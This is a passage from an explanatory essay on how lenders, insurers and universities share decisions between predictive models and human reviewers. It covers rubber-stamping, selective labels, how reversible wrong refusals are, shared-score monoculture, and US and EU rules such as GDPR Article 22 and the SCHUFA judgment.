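# Human and model co-decision in credit scoring, insurance underwriting and admissions

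## What is a co-decision, and which decisions is it meant for?

In a co-decision, a predictive model proposes an outcome for one person's case, and a named reviewer settles the case before the outcome takes effect. The standard examples are credit, insurance and university admissions. Institutions in these fields must make forecasts about thousands of strangers (will this borrower repay, how much will this policyholder claim, will this student finish the degree), and a model can do this quickly and cheaply. A reviewer settles each case because the forecast may be wrong about that applicant, who would then lose money, protection or an opportunity.

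Suppose a freelance translator asks a bank for a loan of €12,000. The bank's model uses her income, debts and payment history to produce a proposal to refuse. A proposal is whatever the reviewer sees of the model's output: a score, a colour, a place in a ranking, or the word "refuse". A loan officer opens the file and has three options.

The loan officer can validate the proposal by confirming it after he has examined the case. He can also dissent by recording his disagreement. If the dissent changes the outcome and the translator gets her loan, it is an override, but a bank may also let its officers record a dissent that doesn't change the outcome. Or he can escalate the case to a second reviewer or to someone with more authority, for instance because the loan exceeds the amount he may approve alone.

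He can also click "confirm" without any examination that could have led him to a different outcome, though no process chart shows this option. This is rubber-stamping, and in the bank's records it may look exactly like validation. The cause is sometimes a full queue and sometimes automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available information contradicts it.

### Scores, cut-offs and mistakes

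A credit score is a forecast squeezed into one number. Whatever scale the lender uses, the number stands for an estimated chance that the borrower will default, that is, fail to repay. The cut-off is the value at which the proposal flips from approval to refusal, and simple arithmetic suggests where to put it. If the bank earns €1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €9,000 on a default, lending pays on average as long as the chance of default, p, satisfies

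(1 − p) × 1,000 > p × 9,000, which holds when p is below 10%.

In general, the break-even point is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The model estimates the translator's risk at 12%, so it proposes a refusal.

A wrong approval is a loan to someone who then defaults, and a wrong refusal turns away someone who would have repaid. Wrong refusals are far more common near the cut-off than one might expect. If the model's estimate is right, the translator has an 88% chance of repaying, but the bank refuses her because one default wipes out the earnings on nine good loans. The formula does not include what she loses by being refused.

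A reviewer cannot prevent most of these wrong refusals, because nobody can tell which 12 applicants in 100 will default. But he can find estimates based on bad or missing information. For example, the translator's income may have dipped for four months because she was on parental leave, or her file may list a debt as unpaid that she settled two years ago. Once that is corrected, her estimated risk may fall to 6%, well inside the range where the bank wants to lend.

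A bank learns that an approval was wrong when the borrower misses payments, but it never learns which refusals were wrong. This gap in the data is called selective labels. A "label" is the outcome a model learns from, and earlier decisions determine which applicants get one. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on comparing algorithms with human decision-makers, uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant skips the hearing only if the judge released that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Insurers likewise never see the claims of people they turned away, and a university never sees how a rejected applicant would have done in its courses.

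Suppose the model overrates the risk of freelancers and the bank refuses most of them. The next version of the model is then trained on data that contain few freelancers who repaid, so little in those data contradicts the mistake. The bank also cannot grade its reviewers properly from its own records. When an officer overrides a refusal, the bank makes the loan and eventually learns whether the applicant repays, but this tests his judgement only on the applicants he picked. When he validates a refusal or overrides an approval, the bank makes no loan and cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

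Measuring reviewers therefore requires specially designed tests. An institution can add seeded cases to the queue, which are test files whose proposals it knows to be wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers correct. Another measure, algorithmic sensitivity, is how much more often the outcome is favourable when the reviewer sees the higher of two plausible scores for the same person. It can be measured without knowing the right answer. A reviewer who ignores the model has a sensitivity of zero.

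### Which decisions to share

Few institutions could afford to review every automated output this way, so the case for co-decision depends on sorting decisions into three groups. The machine alone makes decisions that have little effect on the applicant and are easy to undo, such as requesting a missing payslip. People make the decisions that can do irreparable harm, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for urgent treatment. A model may supply information for these decisions, but it does not propose the outcome. Co-decision is for the remaining decisions, which matter to the applicant but can still be corrected.

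The sorting uses two criteria, material impact and reversibility. A decision has material impact if its effect on a person's money, protection or opportunities is large enough to matter to their life. It is reversible if the institution can correct it in time to restore most of what the person lost. Timing matters because a bank can reverse a refusal at any date, but if the translator needed the money for a deposit due on Friday, a correction on Monday restores very little. Whether refusals of credit, cover and university places are reversible in this sense is an open question, and the middle group depends on the answer. The sorting also doesn't assign a group to decisions that matter little but can't be undone, such as withholding a discount that ends tonight.

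Published schemes for dividing work between people and AI combine overlapping criteria in different ways. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for organisations that run autonomous software, outlines graduated safeguards for a bank. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, derives a four-cell matrix from research and bank announcements, and one of the cells is called co-decision. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from a management research centre, draws on thirty interviews with executives at nine companies. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, offers a decision table for project teams that work with AI. The four schemes would treat the translator's file quite differently.

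| Scheme | Criteria | What would happen to the proposed refusal |
|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* | Reversibility, amount, level of risk | A person validates it first if it exceeds a threshold; intermediate cases get supervision after the fact |
| Sisodia | Consequence and reversibility on one axis; strength of independent verification on the other | Co-decision if an independent check is strong; otherwise a person decides and the model mainly supplies information |
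| MIT CISR | Ambiguity; risk, which includes reversibility | If the data settle the answer, people monitor and handle exceptions; if not, people lead |
| Bara | Structuredness, verifiability, consequence of error, demonstrated capability | Full review of each output if it is easy to verify and the model has a record; no AI if it is hard to verify or the model is unproven |

Sisodia's use of "co-decision" fits poorly with the usual argument above, that a decision can be shared because someone can still correct it. His matrix puts consequence and reversibility on a single axis, so a decision is either weighty and hard to undo or light and easy to undo. Co-decision is in the weighty, hard-to-undo row, where human sign-off remains mandatory. The matrix has no row for a decision that is both weighty and correctable, as a loan refusal is supposed to be.

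In the MIT CISR briefing, ambiguity means the extent to which the data fail to determine the answer. Two credit managers could disagree about how ambiguous the translator's case is. One might consider it settled because the score is above the cut-off, while the other might see four months of low income that could mean a failing business or a new baby. Under the briefing's approach, the first manager would use a process with guardrails and a person watching for exceptions, and the second would have people lead the decision.

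The two-criteria test omits verifiability, meaning how feasible it is to check an output, which may matter more than either criterion. The loan officer can check that the payslips are genuine and that the debt belongs to the translator, but nobody can check the forecast itself, because of selective labels. If the checks on the file count as strong verification, Bara's table allows a model with an established record to produce the refusal, subject to full human review, but if the forecast itself must be checked, the table bars AI from the task.

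Demonstrated capability is Bara's most demanding criterion. A system starts as "unproven" on each new type of task, regardless of its general abilities, and only evidence from closely supervised work can raise the rating. Promotion to more autonomy takes a recommended minimum of three working cycles for the first step and eight for the last, but a critical error leads to immediate demotion.

Some people in the insurance trade would not share these decisions with a model at all. Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Decision Rights Should AI Have?*, an opinion piece, reserves for people any decision that materially affects someone's livelihood or access to coverage. It would also withhold the model's recommendation from them, arguing that once people have seen "deny" they measure every other thought against it. The AI could still pull the loss history and model scenarios. Others see material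 impact as a reason to share the decision.

All of these are proposals based on considered judgement, and none is a tested standard. Sisodia calls his matrix a synthesis framework and says explicitly that it is not a regulatory standard. Bara leaves field studies to future work and describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates. The bank safeguards in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* have not yet been calibrated. Interviews with executives can show how companies think about decision rights without showing that their decisions improved.

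### Who sees which cases

The common phrase for all this, "human in the loop", is too broad. Computer scientists mostly use it for people who help to train a model, as *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), points out, whereas regulators mean people who intervene in a system already in use. For systems in use, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

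A bank could staff its lending in any of these ways, or combine them. In one bank, a loan officer decides every application. Another bank automatically approves applicants whose estimated risk is under 8%, refuses those over 15%, and sends the rest to an officer. Sending a case to a person is called a referral, and the range from 8% to 15% is the referral band. The system makes referrals, whereas escalation is done by a person. The translator's estimated risk is 12%, so an officer reviews the application. An applicant at 20% is refused without anyone looking at the case, so there is no co-decision, even if the bank advertises human involvement. Either bank may also have a head of credit risk who studies monthly default and refusal rates and adjusts the cut-offs, but never opens the translator's file.

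*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a better test than the spatial metaphor, based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the application waits, and at most a switch if the refusal goes out anyway, since a switch can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become, and a 24-hour veto window is a switch. An established scale of automation levels puts approval and veto at neighbouring levels, five and six, although the person's causal role differs in kind between them.

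Referral bands show why we must specify which process we are testing. Baum and Laux define a gate as someone the process needs to reach a decision, and a switch as someone who can intervene in a process that always completes by itself. The officer who sees only referred files fits neither definition for the bank's lending as a whole, but he is a gate if we treat the referred files as a separate process. The head of credit risk is what Baum and Laux call an asynchronous supervisor when she reviews last month's refusals, and an anticipatory one when she sets next month's limits. She cannot change the individual decision about the translator in either role.

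A right to correct a model's decision later does not make it a co-decision either, because by then a refusal has already taken effect. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, lists automated credit lending as an example of a human on the loop, provided that people can override the decisions afterwards.

Even a gate may add little if the person forms their judgement through the system. Baum and Laux stress that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they judge independently of the system or through it. One loan officer reads the translator's file and forms a view before looking at the score, while another sees the red light first and reads the file to find what explains it. The first officer gives the bank something closer to a second opinion.

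### Why put a person there at all

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers often place a human in the loop carelessly, and that they should regulate the person and the machine as one system. To do that, policymakers need to know what role the person is meant to serve. The article lists nine roles, which can overlap.

Most people have the corrective role in mind. Crootof and colleagues divide it into error correction, situational correction and bias correction. The translator's file could need all three: it has a settled debt recorded as unpaid, parental leave that the model treats as failing income, and a possible tendency of the model to mark down women who work part-time. In the resilience role, a person acts as a fallback, for example by noticing that a broken data feed has given every applicant an income of zero and taking over. Züger and colleagues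 call for a broader reading of this role and, based on their lending study, add a role for handling special cases, which are applications that do not fit the standard process.

Other roles concern the applicant more than the accuracy of the result. In the justificatory role, a person gives reasons for the decision. The dignitary role is about respect, since an applicant may feel that a human being should at least look at her case before the bank says no, even if the answer stays the same. In the accountability role, a person answers for the result. The remaining four roles are the stand-in (a human presence as proof that someone has attended to human values), friction (slowing the process down), the "warm body" (keeping a human job) and the interface (helping people deal with the system).

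These roles do not ask for the same things. Correcting errors takes time, skill, information and the power to change the outcome. Accountability, in its cheapest form, takes only a name on a form, and that is where the trouble starts. Bara wants a named owner for every AI output because nobody guards quality when responsibility belongs to "the process". Züger and colleagues see the opposite danger, that companies insert a person precisely so that liability has somewhere to land, and they hold that nobody should bear liability without the means to influence the decision. Both are right, and together they rule out the reviewer who signs everything and can change nothing. (EU law, too, looks at more than whether a person is present.)

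### Public acceptance

Institutions also involve people because the public seems to want it. Züger and colleagues cite earlier research in which people initially trusted decisions with a human in the loop more than fully automated ones. A larger survey now covers mortgages and insurance, but it is less directly relevant to co-decision than its headline suggests.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, analysed the answers of 777 people in the United States, whom they recruited through the online platform Prolific between April and August 2025. Each participant received one of four scenarios at random, imagined being the person concerned, and rated two arrangements on a five-point scale from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable. These are the shares who found each at least somewhat acceptable:

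| Scenario | An employee assesses the risk | An AI does so instead |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

The preference for the employee was large for mortgages and hiring, small for prison sentences, and not statistically significant for insurance. Participants accepted the AI about as readily for insurance as for mortgages, but their support for the employee was much lower. The insurance scenario involved judging a person's risk of heart disease, and people may not want an insurer's clerk to do that.

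The paper reports a preference for human decision-making (HDM) over automated decision-making (ADM), but its questionnaire uses both terms narrowly. Under HDM an employee assesses the risk, and under ADM an AI assesses it "instead of employees". No participant rated an arrangement in which a model proposes and a person settles the case, so the survey measures support only for the two alternatives to co-decision. The mortgage and insurance scenarios also concern a higher or lower price rather than a refusal, which might well have provoked stronger feelings.

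Some of the participants' distaste for the AI may also be a reaction to how the scenarios described its origins. Before rating the AI, participants in the mortgage scenario read that an insurance company had built it from data on past applicants from minority groups. Those in the insurance scenario read that a medical organisation had built it from the data of patients with depression.

In free-text answers, participants wanted a person to notice young adults, immigrants and gig workers who lack a long credit history. One wrote that a human can "override strict data-based decisions", which comes close to describing a co-decision. Participants also worried about employees' prejudices, moods and sales quotas.

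An older survey, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), did offer the intermediate options. It collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks from everyday life, work and research, and let people choose among four degrees of delegation. In one of these, the AI performs the task and asks a person for suggestions or confirmation, which is roughly a co-decision. The most popular choice was for the person to lead and the AI to help. The average response did not favour full automation for any task. Willingness to delegate was positively correlated with trust in the system, but had no significant correlation with perceived risk, on which nearly every delegation scheme relies. The survey had only about ten responses per task, and people were judging tasks that they would do themselves or ask someone to do, so it provides little evidence of what a refused borrower would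 accept.

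## Can a wrong refusal be undone?

The case for co-decision assumes that an institution can undo the effects of a wrong refusal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to AI agents, defines reversibility as the degree to which someone can undo a task's effects, and gives flagging a database entry as an example of a reversible task. That holds for most databases, but a flag in a credit record can cause someone to lose a home before anyone removes the flag.

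A refusal is reversible for a particular applicant if the institution can still change the outcome, she finds out that the refusal may be wrong, the correction comes in time, and it restores most of what she lost. If any of these conditions fails, the refusal is final in practice. People who describe loan refusals as reversible tend to mean only that the bank can change its decision.

### A flat, a life policy and a university place

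Suppose the translator now wants to buy a flat for €300,000 and applies for a mortgage of €240,000. The seller gives her three weeks to show that she has the money. The bank refuses because her credit record still lists the debt she settled two years ago. The bank can reverse the refusal. She may also find out what went wrong, since she knows she paid the debt and will recognise the mistake if the bank's letter mentions it.

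Correcting a wrong refusal can take months, even if everyone meets the legal deadlines. US law allows a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant about a refusal. If she has to request the reasons to know what to dispute, the lender may take another 30 days to provide them. A credit bureau, the company that keeps her credit record, then normally has 30 days to investigate the entry she disputes. The correction can therefore arrive 90 days after she applied, before the lender has looked at her application again.

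By then she can get the mortgage, but the flat is gone. Her loss depends on the market. If interest rates have risen from 4% to 4.5%, a loan of €240,000 over 25 years costs about €67 more a month, or roughly €20,000 over the term. If she finds a cheaper flat the following week, she may have lost nothing. So a mistake that the bank could reverse for someone who is still browsing can be irreversible for someone with an accepted offer.

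Preventing the mistake helps such a buyer more than any appeal. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority seems to be taking a similar view. Retail Banker International reports that the regulator wants mortgage lenders to consider a borrower's complete and current finances instead of ruling people out over small or old credit problems. It also plans to make it easier to offer repayment options that suit uneven incomes, including those of the self-employed.

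A wrong refusal is harder to undo in insurance, because the applicant's health can change before the appeal is decided. Suppose a man of forty applies for €200,000 of life cover, and the insurer declines because its model has treated one high blood pressure reading as a chronic illness. He appeals, but before the insurer answers, a doctor diagnoses him with cancer. If the insurer reviews the application using his current health, it will refuse again, this time for a reason that didn't exist when it made the mistake. To restore what he lost, it would have to assess him as he was on the original date and backdate the policy, knowing that it will probably have to pay out, and an ordinary appeal procedure does not oblige it to do that.

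A declined health policy works the same way, except that the loss is medical bills. In the United States, insurers have been unable to refuse major medical cover on health grounds since 2014, so the problem there mostly concerns short-term and supplementary policies. A refusal can also affect later applications, because life insurance forms often ask whether another insurer has ever turned the applicant down.

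A wrong refusal is hard to undo at a university because places are scarce. Suppose a course has 1,000 places and a model misreads a foreign transcript, ranking an applicant 1,040th instead of 980th. If the university corrected the mistake in July, she would get an offer and the person ranked 1,000th would not. By September that person has moved onto campus, and no university will take away his place. It must either find an extra place, which may be impossible in a course with a fixed number of laboratory benches, or offer her one for the following year, in which case she loses a year and perhaps a scholarship.

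She also has little reason to suspect a mistake, because selective courses reject many good applicants. A typical admissions appeal lets her argue that the university departed from its own procedure or overlooked relevant information, but not that it misjudged her academic merit. She could appeal over the misread transcript if she knew about it, but probably not over a model that undervalues her type of school, because the university could call that academic judgement.

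### The mistakes that nobody reports

Because of selective labels, a bank's records show its wrong approvals but not its wrong refusals. An institution learns of a wrong refusal only if the applicant works out that it was a mistake and complains, and applicants rarely know whether they should have been approved.

Some wrongly refused applicants drop out at each step towards a remedy, and these losses compound. Take 1,000 wrongly refused applicants at a bank that can always change the outcome. Suppose 200 of them suspect a mistake and contest it, 120 of these get an answer in time, and for 90 of those the answer restores most of what they lost. The bank can truthfully describe all 1,000 refusals as open to correction, even though 910 of the applicants do not get back most of what they lost. These numbers are invented, and the 90 would be lower if whoever handles the complaints failed to recognise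 some of the mistakes.

Few appeals may mean that a bank makes few mistakes, or that its refusal letters give people nothing to object to. If 40 of 100 appeals succeed, that rate describes only applicants who had a reason to suspect an error and the energy to pursue it. It can't be applied to the thousands who didn't appeal. To find out how often those refusals were wrong, an institution would have to re-examine a random sample of them.

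For most wrongly refused people, the review before the refusal takes effect is the only one they will get. The first reviewer therefore needs to be thorough, contrary to the common argument that they can work quickly because an appeal will catch what they miss.

### When every lender uses the same score

Normally the best remedy for a wrong refusal is another lender. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy person is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000, so almost everyone who deserves a loan gets one by trying elsewhere. If all five use the same score with the same cut-off, the chance is 1 in 10, because anyone refused by one lender is refused by the other four.

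Real lenders are somewhere in between, but even partial overlap in their mistakes makes five wrong refusals much more likely. Suppose that 4 of those 10 percentage points come from something the lenders share, such as a false entry in a record that all five consult, and that each lender's other mistakes are independent. The chance of five refusals is then about 4%, or 4,000 times the figure for fully independent mistakes. The usual name for this problem is algorithmic monoculture.

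Overriding a wrong refusal helps less than it seems to, because it doesn't correct the data behind the refusal. If a loan officer notices that an applicant has settled a debt the credit bureau still lists as unpaid, and approves the loan, the applicant gets her money, but the next lender will see the same false entry. She needs the bureau to correct its record. Under US law, she can also ask it to notify anyone who received her credit report in the previous six months, though those lenders have no duty to reconsider her application.

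Correcting the record doesn't help with the other mistake, which is that the model treats her months of parental leave as a sign of a failing business. Her income really did fall, so the bureau has nothing to correct. Unless the score's developer changes the model, she has to hope for an attentive reviewer at each lender she approaches.

US law lets a consumer add a short statement to her credit file if a dispute doesn't resolve the matter. The translator could use it to explain the leave. Such statements don't affect a conventional credit score, however, so the explanation can help her only if a person reads the file, which is a modest but concrete argument for co-decision.

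### What a refused applicant can demand

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify a refused applicant. The lender must either state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. Failing to reach the lender's qualifying score is not an acceptable reason. The lender must name the factors behind the result, such as length of employment or overdue debts, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

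The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties if a credit report contributed to the refusal. The lender must name the bureau, disclose the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. With these two notices, the translator would probably find the settled debt. They would help less with her parental leave, because "insufficient income" looks like a fact about her life and she would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

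The 2026 revision of Regulation B doesn't appear to have changed any of this. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule took effect on 21 July, eliminated the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. The effects test had allowed challenges to lending practices that were neutral on paper but hit a protected group harder. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the consumer finance regulator's own summary, presents the amendments as a clarification of lenders' obligations, whereas NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from a consumer law centre, describes them as gutting fair-lending enforcement. The loss of the effects test matters a good deal for shared scores. An individual notice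 can expose a false entry, but someone has to compare results across many applicants to find that a score underrates a whole group, and Regulation B now gives people less reason to do so.

EU law goes further on explanations, although the leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), was slow. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the company had arrived at its assessment, it sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the information she received showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment the operator had relied on.

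In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company owed CK meaningful information, or at least proper reasons for withholding it. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce it. CK sued again, and in 2022 the Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she had first won. Even then the dispute wasn't over, because the Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the case (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

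The judgment gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank might tell the translator, for example, that it would have approved her loan if her income from March to June had matched the rest of the year. She would see at once that those were the months of her leave, which she could not have learned from the reason "insufficient income".

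A short explanation is easy to understand but hard to check. The Vienna court's expert wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the answer. The Court of Justice instead held that CK can use her general right of access to see her data and the credit profile that the operator received, and that the company must explain why that profile differs from the score it sent her. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. The Court also held that EU law does not permit Austria's rule that generally denied access where a trade secret was at stake.

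Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this right to an explanation belongs to people who face a solely automated decision. The Court's SCHUFA judgment extends that category to scores on which a lender draws strongly, but a bank whose officers actually examine each file can argue that its decisions fall outside it. More thorough human review therefore weakens the applicant's claim to an explanation under this rule.

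Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation takes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person was involved in the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and university admissions. If the decision significantly affects an applicant in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. She cannot use Article 86 to demand a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

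Under Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, an applicant whose creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express her own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. This wording plainly covers co-decisions. The lender must inform her of a rejection without delay and, where it used automated processing, tell her about her right to human assessment and how to contest the result. It must also keep the information it relied on, which helps whoever reviews the case. But Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different reviewer, so the officer who confirmed the refusal may also be the one who reviews it.

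Under the same article, a lender that approves a loan cannot later cancel the agreement or change it to the borrower's disadvantage because of a faulty assessment, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. This is sensible, since she may already have spent the money. An applicant who is wrongly refused gets no comparable protection, even if she has planned her life around the loan, and is entitled only to ask again.

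Whether she can use Article 18 yet depends on where she lives. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and its rules apply from 20 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas* (2026), the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 states in January 2026, and on 1 October it gave 16 of them two months to comply or risk a case before the Court of Justice. Ireland was among the 16, but its regulations now apply from 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). Greece's law applies from the same date, as Bernitsas' *Greece’s New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026) explains, and Greece was not among the 16.

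Portugal was further behind. ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo* (2026), an opinion piece published a few months before the rules were due to apply, noted that nobody knew of even a draft law. A borrower cannot invoke a directive directly against a private lender, so without a new national law she can only ask a court to interpret existing national law in light of the directive.

None of these rules covers everyone. The table shows which of them would help in the three cases above.

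| Rule | Refused mortgage | Declined life or health policy | Rejected university application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Yes | No | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | If a bureau's report played a part | If a bureau's report played a part | Not normally |
| GDPR right to an explanation (EU) | If the decision counts as solely automated | If the decision counts as solely automated | If the decision counts as solely automated |
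| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (EU) | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | If a high-risk system's output is the basis | If a high-risk system's output is the basis | If a high-risk system's output is the basis |

The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive has the most complete procedure, but it covers none of the three. It excludes mortgages and other loans for buying property. It covers the translator's €12,000 loan unless she wants the money for a flat. If she does, an older directive on mortgages requires the lender to tell her promptly about a refusal and, where applicable, that it used automated processing, but gives her no equivalent right to a review.

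### Can reversibility be designed in?

Many of these decisions arguably don't belong in the shared group. If a refused mortgage or life policy is often final in practice, the sorting from the previous section would place it with the decisions that people make themselves. Insurance Thought Leadership already favors keeping decisions about access to coverage there. Sisodia holds that an institution should delegate more only when a decision is verifiable, reversible and bounded enough for its consequences, and he uses his matrix to explain why banks can automate document summaries earlier than credit approval.

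Reversibility depends partly on procedure, which institutions can change. If a lender assesses the translator before she starts looking at flats, no seller is waiting, and she has weeks to find the false entry and get it removed. This works only if the early assessment is thorough, because a lender that runs a quick check in spring and reviews the file properly in June has only postponed the refusal. US mortgage lenders can also request a "rapid rescore", a paid service through which a bureau usually updates a disputed record within days, so the 30-day limit is evidently not technically necessary.

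For insurance, the equivalent is interim cover. Many US life insurers offer temporary cover to applicants who pay the first premium with the application, but it normally ends when the insurer declines, which is when the man with the misread blood pressure starts to need it. Extending it until the end of the review would not cost much. If one in 500 people like him dies in a given year, the expected cost of €200,000 of cover is €400 a year, or about €33 for 30 days. Even if his risk is five times as high, the 30 days would cost about €164. A more serious problem is that people who know they are ill would contest every refusal just to get an extra month of cover. An insurer could charge for that month and exclude conditions the applicant already knew about.

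A university can reserve places for applicants who win an appeal. Suppose it rejects 5,000 applicants, 2% of them appeal, and one appeal in ten succeeds. It then needs ten places, or 1% of a course of 1,000. Once it has settled the appeals, it can offer any remaining places to the waiting list, though people on that list will hear a few weeks later.

These measures make the reply fairly convincing for students and ordinary consumer loans, but less so for insurance, where they cover only people who contest the refusal. They don't help anyone who never suspects a mistake. But the objection is also incomplete, because a refusal that a loan officer reaches without a model is just as final for the person who loses the flat. Irreversibility is a reason to take more care before a refusal takes effect. It is a reason to withhold the model's proposal only if the proposal makes the reviewer less careful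 or less accurate, which is an empirical question.

Sorting applications by product is too crude, because "consumer credit" covers both an applicant who would like a new kitchen at some point and one who needs a deposit by Friday. Only the first can wait for a refusal to be reviewed. A bank could ask on the application form when the applicant needs the money, and send urgent cases to a reviewer who has time to examine them before any refusal.

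## What does the law count as real human involvement?

Some statutes cover only decisions that a machine makes alone, so they may not apply if a bank has a loan officer review its model's output before refusing an applicant. A court may then have to decide whether the officer contributed anything to the decision. Other statutes apply whether or not a person is involved.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

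Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the right as a prohibition, so an institution can breach it even if no applicant invokes the right.

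A bank may fully automate a decision only if that is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, she can give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. An insurer that wants to automate decisions using health data also needs the applicant's explicit consent to the use of those data, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

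The legal results therefore differ greatly depending on whether a person is involved before a decision or after it. At the bank with the referral band from 8% to 15%, an applicant at 20% is refused automatically. Article 22 covers that refusal, so the bank needs an exception and will usually owe her a human review if she asks. The translator, at 12%, has her file sent to an officer before she is refused. If he really examines it, Article 22 doesn't apply, and she can't use it to demand another review. If he only clicks "confirm", she may be worse off than the applicant who was refused automatically, because nobody has examined her case and the bank will claim that somebody has.

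The GDPR does not define "solely". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an institution can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Under the guidelines, the institution should also record the person's role in its data protection impact assessment.

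### What the SCHUFA judgment held

The leading judgment on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders but does not itself refuse loans. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

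In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The remaining condition was a significant effect on OQ, and the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer with an insufficient score "in almost all cases".

Under the ruling, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, an agency's automated scoring is itself automated individual decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

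The Court classified the agency's scoring as the decision and did not classify the lender's refusal. Summaries of the case often go further, but the Court did not hold that a lender who relies heavily on a score has made a solely automated decision. It also did not ban credit scores, because an agency can still use one of the three exceptions. The Court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to settle whether German law supplied one. That court had already expressed serious doubts, partly because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

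The Court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The judgment therefore makes it harder to avoid the rules by having a loan officer sign the refusal, since the agency's scoring can itself count as a decision.

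The Court gave no percentage for how strongly a lender must draw on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the Court's conclusion rests on the referring court's factual finding about refusals. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below an agency's threshold and the bank's officers approve 15 of them, so the bank refuses 98.5%. Officers who confirm every refusal without reading the files would produce a figure like that, and so would careful officers working with a very good score. The refusal rate therefore shows how much the score matters to the outcome, but little about how carefully anyone read the files.

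The judgment also leaves open the case where a lender runs its own model, as the translator's bank does, and no agency is involved. The broad meaning of "decision" could cover an in-house score too, but the argument about a gap in protection is much weaker here, because the bank both refuses the loan and has access to the formula. A court would probably have to look at what the loan officer did.

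### What Uber's reviewers had done

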